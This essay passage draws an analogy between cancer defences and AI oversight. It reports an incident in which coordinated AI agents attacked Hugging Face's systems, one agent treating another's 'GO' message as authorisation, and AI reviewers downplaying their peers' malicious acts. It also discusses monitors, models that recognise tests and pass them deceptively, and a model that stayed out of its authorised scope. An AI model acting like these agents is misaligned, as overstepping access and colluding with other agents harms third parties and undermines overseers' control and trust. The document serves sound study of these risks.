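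METR counted 533 agents that were already active on the board before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then treated the message as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

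The figure of 90% overstates how readily an average agent would join such an attack. Most of the agents in the test never used the board, and those that did were often stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unusually persistent research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training models to work together. So the incident shows that many similar agents can adopt a shared aim that nobody gave them, but not that every group of AI systems would do so.

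OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its agents had done. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, and the company connected this to Hugging Face the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

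Afterwards, OpenAI withdrew the research model from use and paused some of its training. It now requires AI monitors to read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol whenever that model uses tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to stop any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

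The incident is evidence against the simplest hope for pooled oversight, that AI systems will stay separate because their developers have told them to or put them in separate test environments. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's proposal, because his systems would answer questions and have no goals of their own, whereas these agents could act for days and share what they learned. But his proposal still depends on the systems staying separate, and a superintelligence would probably find more ways around that separation than these agents did.

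The incident also didn't test whether AI overseers would side with the agents they watch, because OpenAI hadn't switched on its reasoning monitors for these tests. When OpenAI later ran the monitors on records of the incident, they flagged the agents' behaviour very effectively. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is evidence that AI overseers help, but it comes from OpenAI, which built the monitors and had studied the incident before running them on it.

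METR's inquiry shows why trust would still be a problem. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for people to read in the six days available, so it delegated much of the reading to agents running on Sol. These agents often sided with the agents they were reading about, and one played down an obviously malicious act. METR didn't catch any of them lying, but it couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it about an incident Sol had taken part in.

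Even AI agents that cooperate openly may be harder to oversee than a single agent. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A team of AI overseers might have the same weakness.

### Independence, shared purpose and time

A body's T cells have a common purpose but different blind spots, a combination that is hard to achieve in AI. Nearly all the body's cells carry the same genes, so a T cell usually gains nothing from helping a tumour that will kill them both. T cells also carry a huge variety of receptors, so one may catch an abnormal cell that another misses.

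Copies of one AI model have the same blind spots, and being copies doesn't ensure that they share their overseers' purpose. The agents on OpenAI's message board worked well together, but for an aim that their overseers opposed. Choosing models from different developers should make the overseers' mistakes more varied, though less so as models improve. It doesn't make the models loyal either. Human overseers would add more independent judgement and have a clearer interest in keeping people safe, but there are too few of them to check everything.

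Developers can measure some of this in advance by hiding known flaws in work that the AI is about to submit and recording which overseers catch each one. A good new panel member would catch flaws the others miss, even if it caught fewer overall. Developers could also test whether an overseer still reports a flaw when another AI urges it not to. An overseer that recognised these tests might behave differently in a real case, so passing them would be necessary but not sufficient.

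The overseers also have to organise faster than the AI. Within three hours of the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI's security alert came 11 days after that first message. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after the main attack began, but by then they had reached several of its databases and private code repositories.

Overseers who start organising only after an attack has begun will be too late. The body responds to a new cancer within days partly because it made suitable T cells before the cancer existed. AI companies would similarly need to agree beforehand on who watches which systems, who can shut them down, and how to warn one another. Evolution developed the body's defences by trial and error over billions of years, but people may have to get these agreements right before they face an AI that can organise against them.

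## Does control from inside the agent still work when the agent is stronger?

Much of a body's defence against cancer works from inside the cell, whereas overseers act on an AI from outside. A damaged cell usually stops dividing or destroys itself before any other cell has to attack it, so this defence doesn't require anything stronger than the cell. If training gave an AI a similar restraint, its overseers might not need to be stronger than the AI.

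### How cells stop themselves

The best-known inner control is p53, a protein made from the TP53 gene. It can pause a damaged cell's division, make the cell destroy itself, or cause senescence, in which the cell stays alive but stops dividing. Damaged DNA, an active cancer gene, or trouble with the cell's energy supply can switch p53 on, according to *Exploring the Genetic Orchestra of Cancer*.

Control from inside the cell doesn't rely on the cell being weak. A cell that was much better at finding food or moving through tissue would still stop dividing if its p53 worked.

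But evolving tumours often lose p53. *The guardian of the genome meets immunotherapy* reports changes to TP53, the p53 gene, in nearly half of all cancers, ranging from 10% of some types to 90% of others, and more than 7,000 different TP53 mutations listed in databases. A tumour can also lose the protein while the gene stays intact. According to *Tumor biomarkers for diagnosis, prognosis and targeted therapy*, p53 is broken down when a cell makes too much of another protein, MDM2, or when certain viral proteins are present.

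One such loss makes others more likely. *Environmental Carcinogenesis as a Stochastic Evolutionary Failure of Senescence-Control Systems* explains that cells without working p53 keep dividing despite damaged DNA, and so have more chances to pick up further cancerous changes. Tobacco smoke and ultraviolet light often damage TP53 or the genes that regulate it, so the same exposure can make a cell dangerous and disable the control that would have stopped it.

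The nearest equivalent in an AI would be a trained habit of stopping when it notices that it is doing something unauthorised. If developers later reward the model for finishing tasks, and the habit sometimes keeps it from finishing, training will tend to weaken the habit even though nobody intended that. A capable AI could also look for a way around its own restraint if it treated it as an obstacle, whereas a tumour loses p53 by accident and then benefits from the loss.

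Inner control is therefore much safer if the AI has no wish to escape it. A gambler who gives his bank card to a friend may try to get it back, and the cleverer he is, the more likely he is to succeed. Someone with no interest in gambling won't try, however clever she is. p53 is more like the friend with the bank card, because a cell lineage that gets rid of it often does better for a while. People who hope that inner control will work on a superintelligence need an AI more like the person with no interest in gambling.

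### Surroundings that restore order

Healthy surroundings can bring some cancer cells back under control without killing them. Mintz and Illmensee (1975), in *Normal genetically mosaic mice produced from malignant teratocarcinoma cells*, took cells from a mouse tumour that had been growing in live animals for eight years and injected them into very early mouse embryos. They obtained 93 live, normal animals. Many genetic markers let them distinguish the embryos' cells from the tumour's. Some of the mice were mosaics, with normal tissue descended from both.

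The embryo gave these cells signals they could still respond to, rather than overpowering them. Other cancers may be less responsive. Teratocarcinoma cells already resemble those of an early embryo, and the ones in this experiment had kept a normal number of chromosomes. A tumour with badly scrambled DNA might not follow the same signals, and an adult body can't provide an embryo's surroundings anyway.

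Michael Levin's group has tested whether electrical signals can have a similar effect. Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane, and in cancer cells this voltage tends to be weaker than normal. In *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, Chernet and Levin (2013) found that the weaker voltage can reveal tumours in live tadpoles and helps them form.

The following year they tested whether healthy cells elsewhere in the animal could help. In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (Chernet and Levin, 2014), they injected 16-cell frog embryos with the instructions for a cancer-causing protein, which causes tumour-like growths in up to half of such embryos. In some embryos they also injected a distant cell with instructions for a channel that strengthens that cell's membrane voltage. Growths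 then appeared in roughly 30% to 40% fewer embryos, although the cancer-causing protein was still present.

The effect didn't depend on one channel. Raising the embryos in water with extra chloride, which strengthens the voltage through channels the cells already have, reduced growths by a similar amount. Putting a defective version of one of these channels into the healthy cells eliminated the benefit. Chernet and Levin think the signal may travel through butyrate, a small molecule that the tadpole's bacteria produce and that can change which genes a cell uses.

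A later experiment used light-sensitive channels, this time in the cancer-prone cells themselves. Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, found that 24 hours of light pulses cut the number of embryos with growths by almost a third. When they turned on the light only after growths had formed, the growths returned to normal in 31% more embryos than without it. Three drugs that doctors use or have tested against human cancers did not affect these growths.

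These results are intriguing but modest. If half the embryos would otherwise have developed growths, cutting that number by a third still leaves growths in one embryo out of three. The growths share many features with tumours, but they arise within days in a developing tadpole rather than over decades in an adult. It is also unclear which voltage a doctor should aim for, since *The Bioelectric Code* notes that similar changes have made cells die in some studies and multiply in others. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* concludes that abnormal voltage is partly a result of cancer and a cause only in some settings.

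Even so, the experiments make it plausible that a body can sometimes correct a cell by restoring the signals around it. Whether that works depends on how well the cell can still respond and has little to do with its strength. The AI counterpart would be a model that still accepts correction after its behaviour has gone wrong.

### Genes and the brains they build

Biology has at least one case in which the weaker party seems to control the stronger. Genes can't see, learn or plan, but they build brains that can, and most animals use those brains in ways that help their genes spread. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggests that AI researchers should study how this came about, an approach he calls biomimetic alignment. In his comparison, genes stand for people and animal brains for the superintelligent AI that people might build. Genes have no wishes, and when biologists speak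 of their "interests", they mean the effects that natural selection favours.

On Miller's account, genes shape a brain in advance by building the circuits that determine what the animal finds rewarding or unpleasant, and the animal learns the rest. The genes don't supervise its decisions as it makes them. Miller illustrates this with a 1991 computer simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which creatures had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that judged how well things were going. The first network changed with experience, while the creature's simulated genes fixed the second for life. In early generations, the judging networks were so poor that creatures learned to do things like run towards predators. After many generations of selection, the judging networks rewarded mostly useful behaviour, and the creatures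 quickly learned to do it well.

The reward has to be built in because the real consequences often come too late to learn from. An animal that mates with its sibling may have sickly grandchildren, but it will probably never connect the two, and many invertebrates die before they see any offspring. Animals avoid inbreeding because those that lacked the aversion left fewer descendants. Miller also thinks evolution has relied on many specific rewards, such as those for eating and escaping danger, because a single general measure of success would be slow to learn from and easy to exploit. He therefore doubts one master goal would be enough to align an AI.

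The obvious objection is that brains often pursue ends that do nothing for their genes. People use contraception, and in many countries they have too few children to replace themselves. This failure is most striking in humans, the species with the most foresight. A mouse has much the same kind of sexual desire, but it can't invent a way to satisfy it without having young. Human brains have kept many of the specific wants that evolution gave them, including love for their children, and have found ways to satisfy some of them that were impossible when those wants evolved.

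An AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose training teaches it to value something that usually accompanies helping people, such as signs of approval. A weak AI can get approval only by being helpful. A stronger one might find a way to produce the signs of approval without helping, while still acting on the motive its developers gave it.

A defender of the analogy can point out that there are eight billion people, so human genes have not done badly. Selection also still acts on human desires, because people who want more children tend to have more descendants. But that correction takes many generations, and overseers might not have that long to correct an AI that had found a way around its training.

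Miller is cautious because the animals alive today descend from rare successes, after a vast number of failures that people can't safely repeat with AI. One reader objected that we can learn little from this, since evolution solves every problem by trial and error, whether it would be easy or hard for an engineer. That seems right, and it limits what either side can claim. Genes and brains show that a simple process can give a much more capable agent lasting motives, but not how hard it would be for people, who can plan, to choose those motives accurately.

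### Would a smarter AI be better at staying aligned?

Softmax, an AI company co-founded by Emmett Shear, puts more hope in inner control. Its paper *Align to flourish* distinguishes two kinds of alignment. In hierarchical alignment, which the company considers the usual approach at AI laboratories, an AI follows a person's intentions or a set of rules. In organic alignment, the members of a group depend on one another and come to share the goal of the whole group flourishing. Softmax's main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells do very different things day to day but serve the same organism.

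Softmax argues that hierarchical alignment fails when the person or rules at the top are wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter. External control therefore works best "when the AI is weak and you need it least". An organically aligned agent, by contrast, is always learning how to fit in with others, so greater intelligence should make it better at staying aligned.

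The company plans to test this by training AI agents in simple game-like worlds, where small groups would first learn to align with each other. Successful groups would then act as single, larger agents and learn to align with other groups, and so on until the agents were ready to join people. *Align to flourish* is a statement of purpose and gives no results from these experiments.

The argument is strongest for agents that are already cooperative. Someone who wants to help a friend will usually do it better if she understands him well. But understanding helps a con artist too, so intelligence makes an agent better at whatever it is already trying to do. Softmax still has to explain how an AI acquires the shared goal and how anyone would know that it had. The comparison with bodies can't answer either question, because body cells don't become more intelligent, so nobody has seen how that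 would affect their cooperation.

One critic of organic alignment put several of these doubts to Shear online. The critic observed that ordinary alignment research also looks for a state in which a smarter AI becomes better aligned, so this isn't an advantage specific to organic alignment. The critic also thought that the frequent appearance of organic alignment in evolution was weak evidence for it, because evolution can't design from the top down and so could never have properly tried the alternative.

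Shear accepted that his approach has its own way of failing, because every agent has to keep aligning itself and any step can go wrong. He compared these failures to cancers, and the failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. The critic then asked whether a cooperative group would be stable if attack were much easier than defence. Shear replied that cells need to be good at staying aligned and also need an immune system for when that fails. In his view, an AI that tries to grow without limit and take over has already become cancerous. The critic answered that if attackers have too great an advantage, such a defence will be very weak and give people a false sense of security.

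This exchange largely brings back the capability objection. Inner control can make defection rarer, but once an agent has defected, somebody else has to stop it. Suppose a society has *N* AI agents, each with a yearly probability *f* of turning against the rest, and its defences stop a fraction *d* of those that do. The society can then expect *N* × *f* × (1 − *d*) unstopped defections a year.

If each of a million agents has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting in a given year, on average one defects per year. If the defences stop 99% of defectors, one gets through about once a century. If the defectors are strong enough that the defences stop only half, one gets through about every two years. To get back to once a century, the society would have to make defection 50 times rarer. Inner control can compensate for weak defences, but the stronger the AI, the closer to perfect the inner control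 has to be. The calculation assumes that agents go wrong one at a time, which is unlikely if many are copies of one model.

### Prices instead of orders

Lyons and colleagues, who thank Shear for comments on their preprint, also want to align AI by making it part of a larger whole. They say little about giving it the right values. For them, alignment means that agents feel, through shared signals, the effects of what they do to others. Bodies use electrical signals for this, and economies use prices.

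Lyons and colleagues give the example of a shopper whose bread has gone mouldy. She buys another loaf, which pushes the price up slightly, and other shoppers buy a little less bread. They adjust to her need without knowing that she exists or caring about her. Misalignment corresponds to what economists call an externality, an effect on someone who had no say in it, such as noise from a neighbour's party. Lyons and colleagues define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone, the largest goal it can actively pursue. The remedy is to extend the shared signals, such as prices, until they cover the effect.

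One proposal for AI is an "alignment compiler", modelled on an idea for central banks in which traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on how fast the economy grows. The bank tightens its policy when the price shows that traders expect growth above the target, and loosens it when they expect growth below the target, until the price settles at the target. The bank doesn't need a detailed model of the economy because the traders supply the knowledge. Similarly, people and AI systems might trade contracts on outcomes that people care about. The AI's trades would show what it expected to happen and what people would have to do to bring its behaviour into line with theirs.

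Lyons and colleagues think markets would draw honest answers from an AI, because traders who bet against their real beliefs tend to lose money. This argument is sensible for traders who mainly want money, but an AI with another aim might accept losses on misleading trades if they helped it reach that aim. An AI that could influence the outcome might also bet on a bad outcome and then cause it. The preprint describes no test of the idea with AI systems.

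Another problem is that the signals may affect an AI only if it depends on people. In an example from Lyons and colleagues, Alice's noisy parties are worth $10 to her and cost her neighbour Bob $20 in lost sleep. If Bob pays her $15 to stop, both are $5 better off. But if Alice could take the $15 from Bob's house without risk, his offer would give her no reason to stop. Prices influence people because they need things that others own and someone will usually stop them from stealing.

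At present, AI systems depend on people, who own the chips and the power stations, so prices might work reasonably well. They could also influence AI systems that nobody is supervising closely. A stronger AI might need less from people, or be able to take what it needed, and prices would then have less influence on it. Softmax finds the same fault in hierarchical control. Lyons and colleagues say that agents can choose to join a collective or "head off on their own", and that the challenge is to get them to join and stay. This would be harder with an AI that could do more alone.

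Cancer suggests that dependence wouldn't be enough to stop an agent from destroying what it depends on. A tumour depends completely on its host but can still kill it, because no cell in the tumour can foresee the result. An AI with more foresight would avoid that mistake while it needed people, but it might also plan for when it no longer needed them.

An agent can also cooperate because it cares about others, even if it doesn't depend on them. Parents, for example, look after babies who can do nothing for them in return. An AI that cared about people would keep cooperating after it stopped needing them. But its cooperation would then come from its values, which Lyons and colleagues hoped to set aside. So their proposal seems to need an AI that either depends on people or has already acquired the right motives some other way.

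### How would anyone know?

Evidence from recent models is mixed on whether more capable AI behaves better. By OpenAI's own measures, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its permitted limits far better than its less capable predecessor. But in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' account of a Wall Street Journal report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

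The tests may have differed, so this doesn't prove that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor. But it is evidence against the idea that each more capable model will naturally behave better than the last. It is weaker evidence about organic alignment, because OpenAI didn't train its models in the way Softmax recommends. Outside control also worked in this case, since the company found a fault in the model's restraint and withheld it.

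Anthropic rated the risk from its own September model, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low". The two cases don't contradict each other, because each company was judging its own model. But a model might pose little risk even without good inner control, either because it isn't capable enough to do much damage or because the safeguards around it are strong. Neither reason would necessarily apply to its successors.

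If inner control works, overseers don't have to overpower an AI, but they still have to know that it works, and a stronger AI can make this harder to find out. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a new model has harmful aims. A model without such aims always passes their test. If a model with harmful aims would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the new model has them to about 1%. If a model with harmful aims recognises tests well enough to pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.9%. Repeating the same test wouldn't help, because a model that recognised it once would probably do so again.

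A failure is far more informative than a pass, because a model with good inner control should rarely fail. GPT-6.1 Astra's results are slightly reassuring in one respect, because a model determined to be released and skilled at hiding its behaviour would presumably have stayed within its scope until the tests were over.

Doctors can check p53 by testing a tumour sample for known mutations in the TP53 gene. Checking an AI's restraint is harder, because nobody knows where in the model's weights it would be, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal its intentions.

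The best time to check an AI's motives is while it is still too weak to hide them. An AI that passed and wanted to keep its motives might protect them as it grew more capable. But further training can change a model's motives without the model choosing it, much as a mutation can remove p53 from a healthy cell. So developers would have to check again after each round of training, including those in which the model becomes able to fool them. They also have less room for error than a body does. When one cell loses p53, its neighbours and the immune system may still stop it, and most other cells still have p53. If developers wrongly conclude that a model's inner control works, every copy they release will have the same fault.
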